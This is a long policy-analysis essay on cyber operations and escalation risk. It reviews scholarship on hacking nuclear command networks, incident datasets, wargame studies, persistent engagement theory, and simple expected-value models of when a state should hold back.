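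The standard example is from 1998, when American officials preparing to bomb Iraq assumed that Iraq was behind intrusions carried out by teenage hackers. Buchanan and Cunningham give the case less weight because it didn't occur during a major crisis, so nobody had to choose a response within hours. It shows that a government can blame its current enemy by default, but also that this one had time to discover the error. Acton accepts that doubts about the culprit might make a response milder, but adds that an intrusion could also look like the first move of an all-out disarming attack.

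The rival can raise a false alarm even when nobody has broken in. A well-made cyberattack may leave no sign, and in the extreme case a state would discover it only when its missiles failed to launch. According to CSIS's *Cyber-Nuclear Nexus*, Iran identified Stuxnet in 2010, about four years after an early version seems to have got in. A state that believes A's hackers are that skilled can reasonably suspect they are already inside its systems, even if it has found nothing.

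Officials who already fear a cyberattack may mistake a broken component for sabotage. Acton worries about this mistake, which is the reverse of the one Iranian officials made when they took sabotage for faulty parts. The engineers responsible for a failure would also have a motive to blame hackers. A false warning of incoming missiles ends when no missiles arrive, but no comparable event would disprove a suspicion of hidden malware.

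State A can't prevent this kind of false alarm simply by calling off an operation, because the rival has to know about A's restraint and believe it is real.

The fear can also do harm long before a crisis. A state may remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons, because it thinks hackers could use them to block a legitimate launch. Or it may let lower-ranking officers launch without orders from the capital, in case someone cuts communications. If a local communications failure then isolates one of those officers, he may mistake it for an attack.

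### The shape of the network

Acton's mechanisms explain how the rival might misread an operation. In a 2026 article, Schneider considers which networks are most dangerous to attack, and she thinks this depends on how they are built.

A network consists of nodes, such as satellites, command posts or missiles, and the links between them. Percolation theory studies how many nodes or links a network can lose before it stops working. The internet can keep working after losing a very large number of nodes at random, because traffic can take other routes. A network with a few large hubs and few routes between them can collapse after losing only a few nodes or links. States still build centralised networks because such networks are efficient and easy to control. Nuclear weapons need tight control, and making a network efficient, controlled and resilient at the same time is complicated and expensive.

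Schneider combines this feature with entanglement to predict the main danger in each kind of network.

| | Few large hubs, few routes | Many small nodes, many routes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with conventional forces | Inadvertent escalation | Accidental nuclear use |
| Nuclear only | Deliberate escalation | Most resilient, but least efficient and most expensive |

Deliberate escalation comes from certainty about the target. If A knows that a hub serves only nuclear forces, and that losing it would paralyse them for a long time, A may be tempted to disable it and strike first. The danger here is that A's access leads A itself to attack, whereas Acton worries mainly about the rival's reaction.

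If the hub also carries conventional traffic, A is less sure what an attack would achieve. But A also has an ordinary military reason to attack the hub, and may damage the rival's nuclear forces without meaning to. If the traffic is spread across many small shared nodes instead, no single node is as valuable a target. The remaining danger is that the system is too complex for anyone to foresee how it will fail.

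The table implies that if a state reduces entanglement by separating its nuclear network but keeps a few central hubs, it makes mistakes less likely but gives an enemy a clearer target. To avoid both dangers, it has to pay for extra hubs and routes. Schneider presents these predictions as hypotheses derived from network theory. There are no cases of nuclear use after a cyberattack to test them on.

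She applies them first to surveillance. For most of the nuclear age, a few satellites warned of missile launches and rarely did anything else. Losing them would have been devastating, but everybody knew what they were for. Today many sensors in space, in the air, on the ground and at sea support both nuclear warning and conventional operations. An attack on one sensor achieves little, because software can compare its readings with those from other sensors and discard the odd ones.

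However, the data from all these sensors goes to a few processing centres, and an attacker who blinded one might be able to follow up with a nuclear first strike. Cutting a centre's electricity or cooling would probably work only until the backups started, so it would mainly suit a state that was ready to strike immediately. Breaking in through fibre-optic cables or encrypted radio links would be very difficult and would often require physical access. An attacker could also alter the data that the centre uses, which Schneider considers the most dangerous method.

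Weapons have trended towards fewer nodes since the Cold War, as the United States and Russia have kept fewer but more sophisticated bombers, submarines and missiles. Some of these also have conventional missions. Different weapons may share a satellite navigation system or a type of chip, so one flaw could affect many of them. A state that had planted such a flaw throughout its enemy's arsenal might risk a first strike, but planting it would take years of work inside the enemy's supply chains. Schneider is more worried about a crew on high alert whose instruments start to fail. The crew may have very little time to decide whether the cause is a fault or the start of an attack.

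The network's design makes command posts its most vulnerable part. Few people can order a launch, few links connect them to the forces, and orders travel in one direction. This prevents a rogue officer from starting a war, but losing a few nodes could disable the whole network. Schneider therefore rates command posts as the most dangerous targets and the hardest to reach. Of the links that carry their orders, cables on home territory are the most secure. Radio relays are exposed to anyone within range who can break the encryption, and satellite links are easier to attack because their ground stations often stay in one place.

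Schneider's overall ranking, which accounts for both danger and likelihood, puts attacks on trust in data first. Suppose A alters a few reports in the rival's warning system. If the rival's operators find one that is false, they don't know which of the others to believe. The more complex the software that sorts the data, the harder it is for them to check the data themselves, and they may stop trusting the whole system. Schneider fears that if weapons are already on alert and junior officers can launch them, confusion or panic could lead to a launch that no government chose. On this argument, a few false reports could be worse than a blackout, even though a planner might well consider them gentler.

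In the interview, Schneider is more sceptical about inadvertent escalation. She says that scholars love the idea but find it hard to prove, and that the evidence suggests wars more often result from deliberate escalation.

### Whether hackers can get in

The Russian experts Alexey Arbatov, Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2017), argue that nuclear command systems are isolated and highly protected and therefore "in all probability, not vulnerable to cyber attacks", though they say secrecy makes it impossible to be specific. If they are right, A could neither spy on the rival's core nuclear network nor infect it by mistake.

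They make an exception for the radio links to satellites, especially those that warn of missile attack. Russia and the United States both have plans to launch on warning, so someone who disabled these links, or used them to create a false warning, could start an unintended nuclear war. The three authors think a great power is very unlikely to take that risk, and worry more about terrorists or a rogue state in a crisis.

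Other analysts are less confident that isolation protects these systems. At about the same time, the Russian scholar Sergey Rogov called cyber weapons "probably the most dangerous development" among the new non-nuclear threats to nuclear forces, and warned that they could paralyse an entire command system. A later Carnegie Endowment analysis (2018) points out that intelligence agents can carry malware into systems with no outside connection.

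Lindsay stresses how hard it is to attack a nuclear deterrent through cyber operations. Stuxnet took years of preparation and large intelligence resources, and it attacked only a uranium enrichment plant. A working deterrent should be harder to attack. Yet states have shown interest in trying. During the Cold War, an American programme called Canopy Wing combined electronic warfare and information operations to degrade Soviet control of nuclear and conventional forces. More recently, the United States may have interfered electronically with North Korean missile tests.

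Even perfect isolation would not remove the danger, because satellites and radars that also serve conventional forces would still be exposed, and because a false alarm depends on what the rival believes A can do.

### Whether uncertainty makes leaders cautious

Hackers have broken into sensitive military networks, stayed hidden for years and alarmed officials, and a government has blamed the wrong country. But nobody has observed a nuclear-armed government conclude from an intrusion that it was about to lose its deterrent, and then use nuclear weapons or prepare to. Acton and others infer this possibility from how frightened governments might reason.

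*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) raises the opposite possibility, that a government that doesn't know who broke in, or what the malware can do, may prefer to wait. No large dataset of attacks on nuclear command systems exists to settle the matter, so the study used wargames. In these games, fear of cyber vulnerabilities created no immediate pressure to use nuclear weapons first. Schneider says in the interview that this initially puzzled her. The uncertainty made players confused and anxious, but it also slowed them down. Past false alarms about missile attacks also suggest that people are wary of acting on such warnings. Some Chinese experts quoted by Buchanan and Cunningham object that the fear of cyber escalation rests on logical deduction alone, and that in practice states are usually very cautious about answering cyberattacks with military force.

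If this view is right, p is lower than Acton's mechanisms suggest, at least for an intrusion that the rival discovers. But even if the rival is cautious, A's own confidence can be dangerous. Lindsay lists 21 ways in which cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation. In the one he considers most dangerous, A secretly disables the rival's nuclear command system. The rival still believes it can retaliate, so it refuses to back down. A knows the rival is wrong but can't say so, because the rival would repair the damage. Each side then has reason to think it would do better by fighting than by giving way, and the two may go to war without anyone panicking or misreading an intrusion. Lindsay stresses that all these scenarios are very unlikely, this one partly because the sabotage would be so hard to carry out.

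## How often cyber operations have led to escalation

Healey and Jervis wrote in 2020 that no state had answered another state's cyberattack with military force. Borghard and Lonergan (2019) write in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* that governments have twice used force against hackers, both times against members of armed groups. The United States targeted Islamic State's hackers in its 2015 drone campaign against the group, and Israel bombed Hamas's hackers in 2019. Schneider wrote that year of an "emerging consensus among researchers" that cyberattacks are not unusually escalatory, as quoted by Marks (2019) in *The Cybersecurity 202*.

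This record is evidence against the first premise of the argument for restraint, that the operation raises the chance of a grave escalation. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely past operations resemble the ones a state might forgo.

### Incidents between rivals

Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness keep a dataset of cyber operations between rival states. The version in the Cato Institute paper covers 272 operations from 2000 to 2016. Each operation is a campaign that may include thousands of break-ins. They sort the operations into disruption (such as flooding a website with traffic), espionage, and degradation (damaging or destroying part of the target's systems). They also score each operation's severity, reserving scores of 7 to 10 for lasting national damage and deaths.

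Within a year, 89 of the 272 operations (33%) drew a cyber response from the target. Fifty-four of these responses were minor, such as defacing a website. Twenty-five of the other 35 were American responses to repeated Russian and Chinese operations. No response scored above 6 for severity. Most were no more severe than the original operation, and the paper describes harsher ones as rare.

The dataset includes only operations that became public, and these figures cover only responses in cyberspace, so an operation may appear among the two-thirds that drew no response even if the target imposed sanctions or indicted the hackers. Healey and Jervis also object to matching each attack with one reply. A government may tolerate several intrusions and then respond to them all at once, or build a larger cyber force, and neither would look like retaliation for a particular attack.

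None of the 272 operations led to war. If all of them carried the same risk, that risk could still be as high as 1.1% per operation, at 95% confidence. Only about 40 were degradation, the type closest to state A disabling its rival's network, and for those the upper limit is about 7%. In the model, the operation brings a benefit of 15, so if the possible loss is 10,000, A should refrain at any risk above 0.15%. The dataset is far too small to show that the risk is below that level, even if every target in it had been a nuclear command network.

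The evidence is more informative about ordinary networks, where the possible loss was 100 and restraint was the better choice only if the risk of that loss exceeded 15%. About 13% of the operations drew a cyber response that was more than minor. Those responses were rarely harsher than the operations that provoked them, so probably few caused the attacker a loss of 100, which is nearly seven times the benefit of attacking. Fear of escalation is therefore a weak reason not to attack a server that hosts propaganda.

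Cyber operations may also bring little benefit. Only 11 operations (4%) seem to have won even a temporary political concession, and in all of them the attacker also used other means, such as sanctions, negotiations or military threats. This is mainly evidence against using cyberattacks to coerce, since spying and sabotage can be worthwhile without a concession.

### Why targets have put up with so much

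Borghard and Lonergan attribute the rarity of escalation to the limits of cyber tools. A state that wants to hit back hard may have no way into a suitable target when a crisis comes, and it can't create one quickly. Its existing tools also stop working over time. In 2019 General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, said such tools rarely lasted six months, whereas a guided bomb might stay usable for 5 to 15 years. As each side learns the other's methods and repairs its networks, the attackers have to stop and look for new ways in. Borghard and Lonergan think these pauses give leaders time to calm down and consider alternatives.

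Even a successful cyberattack may do too little damage to provoke a strong response. A long blackout is a common worst-case scenario. When Hurricane Sandy cut off power to more than 8.5 million Americans in 2012, some of them for weeks, about 50 people died because of the outages. The hackers who attacked Ukraine's grid in 2015 cut off power to 225,000 customers for several hours, with no reported deaths, and few governments would go to war over an outage of that size.

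A state that retaliates in cyberspace can also lose the tool it uses and its access to the target. It first needs time to work out who attacked it, and it may have to expose secret sources to convince its allies.

These are good reasons to expect that hacking a bank or power company won't start a war. They apply less well to nuclear networks. A rival that thinks A is about to disable its missiles doesn't need a cyber weapon to respond, because it still has the missiles. It will also judge the intrusion by what it might lose, even if nobody has been hurt. Borghard and Lonergan also allow that when the stakes are high, a state that wants to escalate but lacks a suitable cyber tool may turn to conventional force, though they expect this to be rare.

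Public opinion may also hold governments back. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked almost 1,100 Americans, recruited through an online labour market, how their country should respond to an attack on its infrastructure. Each respondent read about a cyberattack, an air strike or a nuclear attack (Kreps and Schneider, Good Authority). The nine scenarios all involved a power plant and paired one of these attacks with economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout (Schneider 2018). When the attack killed thousands, 42% supported retaliating with air strikes after a cyberattack, compared with 55% after a conventional air strike and 62% after a nuclear attack.

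Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may find a deadly cyberattack hard to imagine, or may doubt that anyone can identify the culprit. A later survey paper, *Responding to Uncertainty*, says the reason is unclear, since people react similarly to cyber and conventional terrorism. If the nine groups were about equal in size, each percentage comes from roughly 120 people and could be off by about nine points. Even 42% is a lot of support for bombing. In another experiment, described in The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022), Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave found that Americans' preferred response depended heavily on the harm done and who attacked. Public opinion would matter less if the target were a nuclear command network, because leaders might have to respond before the public heard of the attack.

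American leaders have held back after very damaging attacks. Kaminska (2021), in *Restraint under conditions of uncertainty*, attributes this to an aversion to risk. She calls the United States a "risk society", one preoccupied with the dangers that its own technology creates. Its officials fear that they will blame the wrong state, or that malware sent in reply will spread and harm their own country, which depends heavily on computers. In 2017 the Russian malware NotPetya, aimed at Ukraine, spread around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. The US government called it the most destructive cyberattack in history and promised consequences. It then imposed sanctions on five Russian organisations and 19 people, many of them already under sanctions, in a package that also covered election interference and other hacking.

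Kaminska's explanation is hard to test, because a government that saw little to gain from retaliating would behave the same way. She acknowledges that the United States may have retaliated in secret, though she thinks security companies would probably have noticed a significant attack.

If she is right, though, much of the evidence about how targets react concerns one unusually cautious target. State A's rival may be less cautious. Kaminska says that Iran has become adept at retaliation. The US National Security Agency interpreted Iranian attacks on American banks between 2011 and 2013 as a response to Western operations against Iran's nuclear programme. It saw the destructive attack on Saudi Aramco in 2012 as punishment for a similar attack on Iran's oil industry a few months earlier.

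### A cyberattack instead of an air strike

In June 2019 Iran attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone. President Trump called off air strikes at the last minute because he feared that killing perhaps 150 people might lead to escalation. But he allowed a cyber operation, which disrupted Iranian computer systems without killing anyone. Iran did not respond with violence. Healey and Jervis also cite a *New York Times* report that Iran's supreme leader had blocked any large, direct retaliation against the United States and allowed only cyber activity.

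This is the standard example of a cyber operation that lets a leader act without ordering a military strike. The Cato Institute paper gives a similar example involving Russia. After Turkey shot down a Russian warplane, a wave of attacks flooded Turkish banks and government websites with traffic, and Russia did not strike Turkish bases.

Such cases complicate the argument for restraint, which assumes that no safer means offers the same benefit. If Trump would otherwise have bombed Iran, the cyberattack was the safer means, and a rule against it might have made the crisis worse. If he would otherwise have done nothing, any risk from the operation was additional. He had already decided against the strikes, but perhaps only because he had another way to respond. Iran's mild response may also have had little to do with the choice of weapon, since both governments seem to have wanted to avoid a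 war. Iran also had no nuclear arsenal for the operation to threaten.

Leaders don't always accept the substitute. In June 2025 the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, some of them deep underground.

### Four situations

Healey and Jervis accept that cyber operations have worked as a "pressure release", but only during relative peace or when both sides strongly want to limit a conflict. They expect cyber operations to make matters worse in three other situations.

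Healey and Jervis use "spark" for the situation in which cyber conflict itself causes the crisis. They argue that cyber conflict has intensified for decades and that operations once considered risky are now routine. The Pentagon's central cyber force grew from nothing in 1988 to 25 people in 1998, about 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018. They also point out that even technically simple attacks have become bolder, which the growing number of computers to attack would not explain. Foreign hackers broke into both American presidential campaigns in 2008 and only collected information, whereas in 2016 Russia published the emails it stole. The attack on French shops' freezers in October 2026, which started fires, fits this trend.

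The "Pull out the big guns" scenario starts with a crisis over something other than cyber operations, such as territory. Governments that fear a war use cyber weapons they would hold back in calmer times, and their targets are less willing to overlook the attacks. Forces may also keep following peacetime routines. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships dropped depth charges to keep nuclear-armed Soviet submarines down because that was standard procedure. Healey and Jervis expect hacking teams to have even more freedom than those naval commanders.

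The "escalation inversion" comes when war already seems likely. Cyber weapons work best as a surprise, so each side is tempted to use them before the other does. The two authors compare this pressure to the mobilisation timetables that hurried Europe into the First World War. They also find Kreps and Schneider's survey less reassuring than others do. If Americans are reluctant to retaliate for a cyberattack, an enemy may conclude that the risk of trying one is acceptable.

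Healey and Jervis and Borghard and Lonergan all note that cyber weapons don't last. Healey and Jervis expect a state to use a weapon before it expires, while Borghard and Lonergan expect a state to save it because it is lost once used. Both could be right at different times. In peacetime, a state may get a better chance to use the weapon later, but a government that expects war next week has little reason to wait. The calm of the past thirty years is therefore weak evidence of how states would act just before a war.

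Healey and Jervis suspect that cyber conflict has stayed mild because relations between the great powers were mild after 1991. This is largely a prediction, and they say they usually side with the pessimists. But others who are much more comfortable with cyber operations share part of their worry. Fischerkeller (2021), in *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, wants the United States to contest its rivals in cyberspace every day but advises caution in a crisis, which he defines as a dispute over something important in which leaders feel short of time and think war has become much more likely. He found no crises among the disputes in Valeriano and colleagues' dataset, whereas 23% of the disputes in a standard dataset of military disputes involved one.

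Fischerkeller also pointed out that no two nuclear-armed peers had yet used cyber operations during a military crisis with each other. India and Pakistan later fought for four days, in May 2025, without using their nuclear weapons, but one short conflict can't establish how a nuclear power would react to an intrusion into its command network.

Valeriano and Jensen also ran simulations and concluded that cyber options can help to calm a crisis. Fischerkeller objects that, before seeing any options, participants said whether they wanted to de-escalate, and that the researchers had decided in advance which options counted as de-escalatory. The simulations therefore show what people choose when they want to de-escalate, but not how the other side would react. Fischerkeller even expects attacks with reversible effects, often considered the gentlest kind, to backfire in a crisis, because the rival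 may conclude that the attacker is looking for a way out and press harder.

### Crises in wargames

Between 2011 and 2016 the US Naval War College ran a series of crisis games with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. In five of the six games that Schneider analysed, players launched cyberattacks only after using conventional weapons. Some said they feared that a cyberattack could "lead to nuclear war". This caution seems unlike the rush to strike first that Healey and Jervis fear, but its cause is hard to identify because the crises, opponents and available cyber weapons varied from game to game.

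The later game by Schneider and colleagues was closer to an experiment. Its 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour incited an uprising in a disputed region and claimed the territory. In the second, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

The researchers randomly gave some teams an "exploit", a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for a time. They told some teams that the neighbour had such a weapon against them, a "vulnerability". Some teams had both and some had neither.

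| Team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Not given one | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Not given one | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario.

The teams with only a vulnerability were in the same position as A's rival after it learns that A can disable its command network, but they did not rush to use their weapons before losing them. In the first scenario, 60% of the players in these teams said the vulnerability made them more restrained with nuclear weapons, compared with 48% in the second. Some doubted that their weapons would work at all.

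But several vulnerable teams planned to automate nuclear launches or let junior commanders order them. One team, which also had an exploit, told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if anyone successfully attacked the command network. Against a rival with such orders, a cyberattack that A considered limited could start a nuclear war without any further decision by the rival's leaders.

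The exploit made teams bolder. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote plans to disable or destroy the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of those plans relied on a cyberattack. Nineteen combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes. More than 30% of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway. The instructions described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly identical terms, including the same uncertainties, but players had more confidence in their own exploit than fear of the enemy's. This supports Lindsay's worry that A's confidence can be dangerous even if the rival never finds the intrusion.

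The samples were small. If the teams were split evenly among the four groups, 21% is about six teams. Only 16% of the players said they had nuclear expertise. The researchers also made the exploit stronger than a real one is likely to be. Most importantly for A, the teams had no live opponent, so the game measured what they planned to do with a cyber weapon, or when they feared one, but nobody had to respond to an attack on their command network.

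### What a quiet record can prove

A quiet record may mean that cyber operations are safe. It may also mean that states have avoided the dangerous ones.

Suppose states have considered 1,000 cyber operations. Of these, 900 each carry a 0.01% risk of grave escalation, and the other 100 each carry a 2% risk because they threaten something vital. If states carried out all 1,000, the chance of no grave escalation would be 12%. If officials recognised the 100 dangerous operations and rejected them, it would be 91%. But it would also be 90% if all 1,000 operations had carried the lower risk and states had carried out every one. A record without grave escalation therefore suggests that states haven't carried out many dangerous operations, but it doesn't show whether they rejected any. If they did, a government that takes the record as proof of safety and relaxes its rules may start carrying out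 the operations that its predecessors rejected.

There is some evidence that states did turn down cyber operations. In October 2012 President Obama secretly issued a directive that required several agencies to vet offensive cyber operations. Officials had to consider whether a conventional operation would suit the target better, and the rules were meant to keep cyber effects nonlethal and limited. The last years of the dataset thus include American operations that had passed this vetting.

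The Cato Institute paper gives a different explanation, that states use aggressive tactics sparingly mainly because they don't work well. Borghard and Lonergan's account also implies that states could not have carried out many dangerous operations when they might have wanted to. If so, a state gives up little by renouncing them. But nobody has seen how targets would react to these operations, whether states avoided them out of caution or because they lacked the means.

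In August 2018 Trump gave the military more freedom to launch cyber operations, and shortly before the November elections Cyber Command took a Russian online propaganda firm offline. Russia did not escalate, and Borghard and Lonergan count the case as early, limited evidence that the United States can be more assertive without starting a cycle of escalation. But the firm was hardly vital to Russia's security, so we can't infer much from the case about operations against more sensitive targets.

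A would learn more from a few closely comparable cases than from hundreds of loosely related ones. In an earlier example, A should have refrained because it saw a 10% chance that the risk of escalation was 2% rather than 0.01%. If A knew of 20 intrusions into nuclear command networks that the target had discovered during a crisis, and none had led to escalation, its average estimate of the risk would fall to just below 0.15% and A should act.

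No cyber operation is publicly known to have disabled a government's command network when it expected a war. The nearest case is probably the American attempt to disrupt North Korean missile tests by attacking their command and guidance systems. The Cato Institute paper says the operation avoided escalation, though it also failed to stop the weapons programme. But a failed test in peacetime is much less threatening to a government than losing its command network when it expects a war.

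## The argument that holding back gives ground to rivals

Judging by the incident record, hacking an ordinary network seldom leads to anything much worse. When the risk is that small, the case for restraint depends mainly on how much a state gives up by holding back. Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett think it gives up far more than it realises. Their cyber persistence theory is the academic counterpart of the policy of persistent engagement, which they helped shape. Goldman led the team that wrote US Cyber Command's 2018 vision, and officials consulted Harknett on its main concepts.

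### Why a pause costs ground

States cannot keep their distance on computer networks the way two armies can across a border. Perkovich (2022), in *Prescribing a New Paradigm for Cyber Competition*, summarises the reasoning in the book *Cyber Persistence Theory*. The internet as a whole is hard to crash, and a state gains little by crashing it. But billions of separate addresses on it are vulnerable, breaking into them costs relatively little, and someone is always able and willing to do so. The book calls this condition "constant contact".

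A state could respond with good defences alone. According to the theory, this is likely to fail because stopping an intrusion does almost nothing to the intruder. In SMA's *How strategy must align* (2023), Harknett contrasts cyberspace with the Battle of Verdun, where the defence had the advantage and attrition eventually ended the offensives. Hackers who fail to enter one network still have their tools, their staff and many other networks to try. Harknett concludes that a state can stay secure only by continually taking the initiative.

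Most intrusions do limited damage, and no government would go to war over one stolen blueprint. The book uses the term "cyber faits accomplis" for these limited gains, which one state makes at another's expense and the victim usually discovers afterwards. Perkovich's examples include China's theft of aircraft designs, North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts and the American and Israeli destruction of Iranian centrifuges. Over ten years, many small gains can shift the balance of power between two countries without any fighting between them.

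Fischerkeller and Harknett (2019), in *Through Persistent Engagement, the U.S. Can Influence 'Agreed Competition'*, argue that the United States lost ground by holding back. It could have used its early lead to shape cyberspace decades ago. Instead, it discovered only afterwards that other states had stolen its intellectual property, undermined confidence in its institutions and evaded its sanctions. To regain the initiative, they argue, a state has to exploit its rivals' weaknesses while anticipating how they will exploit its own.

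If small gains add up, the model of two states understates what a state loses by refraining. In the model, A gives up a benefit of 15 by refraining, and nothing carries over to the next round. Suppose that each forgone operation also gives the rival an advantage that lowers A's payoff by 2 in each of the next ten rounds. A then loses 35 by refraining, so it should act unless the risk of losing 10,000 exceeds 0.35%, compared with 0.15% in the original model. With an average risk estimate of 0.209%, A should refrain in the original model but act in this one.

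The figure of 2 is invented, and a real one would be very hard to estimate. The calculation also assumes that A's operation would have denied the rival its advantage. An intrusion into the rival's military network does not stop the rival's hackers from stealing blueprints from A's companies.

### Limits that states learn by acting

Supporters of persistent engagement also expect it to make cyberspace more stable. They draw on Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining, in which rivals who can't or won't negotiate may still settle on limits by watching what the other side does and what it reacts to. Fischerkeller and Harknett call the result "agreed competition", which covers cyber activity short of armed attack or its equivalent.

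Fischerkeller and Harknett (2019) explain in *A Response on Persistent Engagement and Agreed Competition* that the competition is "agreed" because states have accepted it by taking part, whether or not they approve of each other's conduct. In one of their examples, North Korea steals money through computer networks while the United States tries to stop it. Yet judging by the public evidence, both avoid operations that would corrupt the currency itself, which could undermine the whole financial system. If limits develop in this way, a state that stays out of the competition has little influence on what they are.

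The book also describes a legal form of this bargaining, in which the United States would declare certain systems off-limits under international law, then treat operations against violators as lawful countermeasures. But Perkovich doesn't see why Russia, Iran or North Korea would comply with rules as Washington interprets them. These governments use hacking to get money, technology and intelligence that they can't easily get otherwise, and they lose little by it as long as they avoid war. China might be more interested in rules because it has more wealth and technology to protect, but it would want to help write them. Perkovich thinks tacit bargaining is too ambiguous to work without some open negotiation.

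The claim that agreed competition is not prone to escalation rests partly on definitions. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018), in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation*, distinguish "interaction" from "escalation". In their later essay, they define interaction to include any increase in the scale or intensity of cyber campaigns that a state means to keep short of armed conflict, and reserve escalation for increases intended to produce effects like those of an armed attack. These definitions are useful for describing years of routine hacking. But a frightened government responds to what it thinks is happening, so an operation that one state regards as interaction can still cross a threshold that matters to its rival.

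The two authors recognize the danger of accidental and inadvertent escalation, and want states to pursue persistent engagement carefully to avoid it. In *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining*, Fischerkeller (2018) also acknowledges that states may disagree or be unsure about which operations are acceptable, because the competition is still maturing.

Fischerkeller and Harknett even make an argument for one-sided restraint. Max Smeets, a scholar of cyber conflict, had raised the case of a state that competes so well that it starts to undermine a rival's core power. The rival might then start or threaten a war. Fischerkeller and Harknett agree, and conclude that a sustained advantage should lead the stronger state to hold back. That reason applies whether or not the rival holds back too. It is particularly relevant to the United States because, according to Perkovich, officials and experts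 from Russia, Iran and China typically assume that American hackers are better than theirs.

### Punishing attacks to prevent more

A simpler objection to restraint is that unanswered attacks invite more. James Miller and Neal Pollard, who broadly support persistent engagement, describe Chinese theft of intellectual property, North Korea's attack on Sony and Russia's social media campaigns as escalation. Fischerkeller and Harknett presume that the attackers escalated because the lack of a firm US response emboldened them. RUSI's *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* calls for swifter and proportionate action against intrusions below the threshold of armed conflict.

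This argument partly conflicts with cyber persistence theory, which starts from the failure of deterrence. According to the theory, rivals have little reason to fear nuclear or conventional retaliation for hacking, because such retaliation would be far out of proportion to the harm. In this view, constant operations may still deter as a side effect, for instance by keeping a rival busy with its own problems.

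Atkins (2021), in *Creating Restraint in Cyberspace*, lists four conditions for deterrence by punishment. The threat has to be clear and credible, the punishment has to hurt, and the rival must be confident that it won't be punished if it behaves. One advantage of a cyber response is that the rival can easily connect it with its own hacking. In 2018 the United States threatened China with economic penalties over commercial espionage, but used the same penalties to press more than 100 other demands, which made the message less clear.

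Cyber signals are easy to misread in other ways. Atkins gives the example of Russian hackers who got into the control rooms of American power companies but did not cut off the electricity. They may have meant this as a warning, but the Americans had to guess at their intent.

The condition about reassurance is especially hard to meet. Healey and Caudill (2020), in *Success of Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace*, doubt that Russia or China could be confident of relief if they moderated their hacking. They might still face espionage, sanctions, indictments and news reports that they regard as hostile. A policy of continuous operations makes reassurance harder, because the rival can expect intrusions whether or not it holds back.

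Deterrence is also a reason to doubt the assumption that the rival will carry on regardless of what A does. A's expected loss from each of the rival's operations is 25, made up of 5 in direct damage and 20 from escalation (a 0.2% risk of losing 10,000). A's own operation falls 5 short of being worthwhile, so A should go ahead if it has more than a one in five chance of preventing one of the rival's operations.

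But an operation can also provoke the rival. At a risk of 0.1%, A gains 5 by acting and loses 15 from each operation by the rival. If A's operation had more than a one in three chance of provoking an extra one in return, A would do better to refrain. A therefore needs to know whether its operations discourage or encourage the rival, and by how much.

### From presidential approval to open offence

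Governments have increasingly acted on the view that restraint puts them at too great a disadvantage. Healey and Caudill describe how, before 2018, American operations with effects in foreign networks required extensive coordination between agencies and often the president's approval. President Obama's secret 2012 directive was part of that system.

In April 2018 Cyber Command published a vision that called for countering attacks close to where they start. That September a new Pentagon strategy used the phrase "defending forward" to describe intercepting threats outside American networks. Congress and the White House gave the military more freedom to do this, including in the networks of friendly countries. Healey and Caudill describe the aim as creating enough friction to moderate a rival's behaviour without provoking more attacks. They also note that allies may object, just as Americans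 would if French military hackers disabled Russian targets in Wisconsin.

The White House released a new Cyber Strategy for America in March 2026. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Cyber Threats and the New Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) records a symposium held the next month, which compared the new strategy with those of 2018 and 2023. In 2018, the first Trump administration complained that Americans took their supremacy in cyberspace for granted. Healey and Snyder find the 2026 strategy "not quite so dramatic", though officials still talk of dominance.

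On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on cross-border cyber-enabled crime that directs the creation of a programme for private companies to carry out hacking operations (Cooper and Chertoff, 2026, *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*). A foreign government that finds an American company's software in its networks may not believe that the company was pursuing criminals.

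In November 2026 Britain, too, publicly confirmed its offensive operations. Such openness could help deterrence by making threats more credible, but it doesn't specify what conduct by any particular rival would bring a response.

### Why constant contest may not bring stability

Jason Healey, who helped set up the first American cyber command in 1998, and the political scientist Jack Snyder challenged the theory in September 2026. They accept that disrupting hackers may be sensible, but they object mainly to the prediction that it will stabilise cyberspace.

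A stable system corrects itself, as a thermostat turns the heating down when a room gets too warm. In an unstable system, one disturbance leads to more. Healey and Snyder look for a self-correcting mechanism in cyberspace. In one theory of empires, expansion stops because power becomes more expensive to project with distance. In the theory of the security dilemma, rivals can feel safe when a dollar spent on defence more than offsets a dollar spent on attack. They see nothing comparable in cyberspace and don't expect it soon.

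Retaliation may feed on itself, because emotion and bureaucratic habits can make each response harsher and rivals have few ways to warn each other that things are going too far. Russia's interference in the 2016 American election shows how this can start. US intelligence agencies concluded that President Putin acted partly because he thought Washington had directed two embarrassing disclosures, the Panama Papers on offshore finance and the Olympic doping scandal. The interference then angered Americans and led to further escalation.

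Tacit bargaining would be easier if both sides had narrow, compatible goals, such as protecting their own power grids. Healey and Snyder think the main rivals have conflicting goals. Putin needs to disrupt Western countries to feel secure. Xi Jinping believes he must steal technology and be able to threaten American infrastructure. The United States doesn't want to give up its cyber capabilities, the strongest in the world, while it has such rivals. More operations may make each side's goals clearer without making them more compatible.

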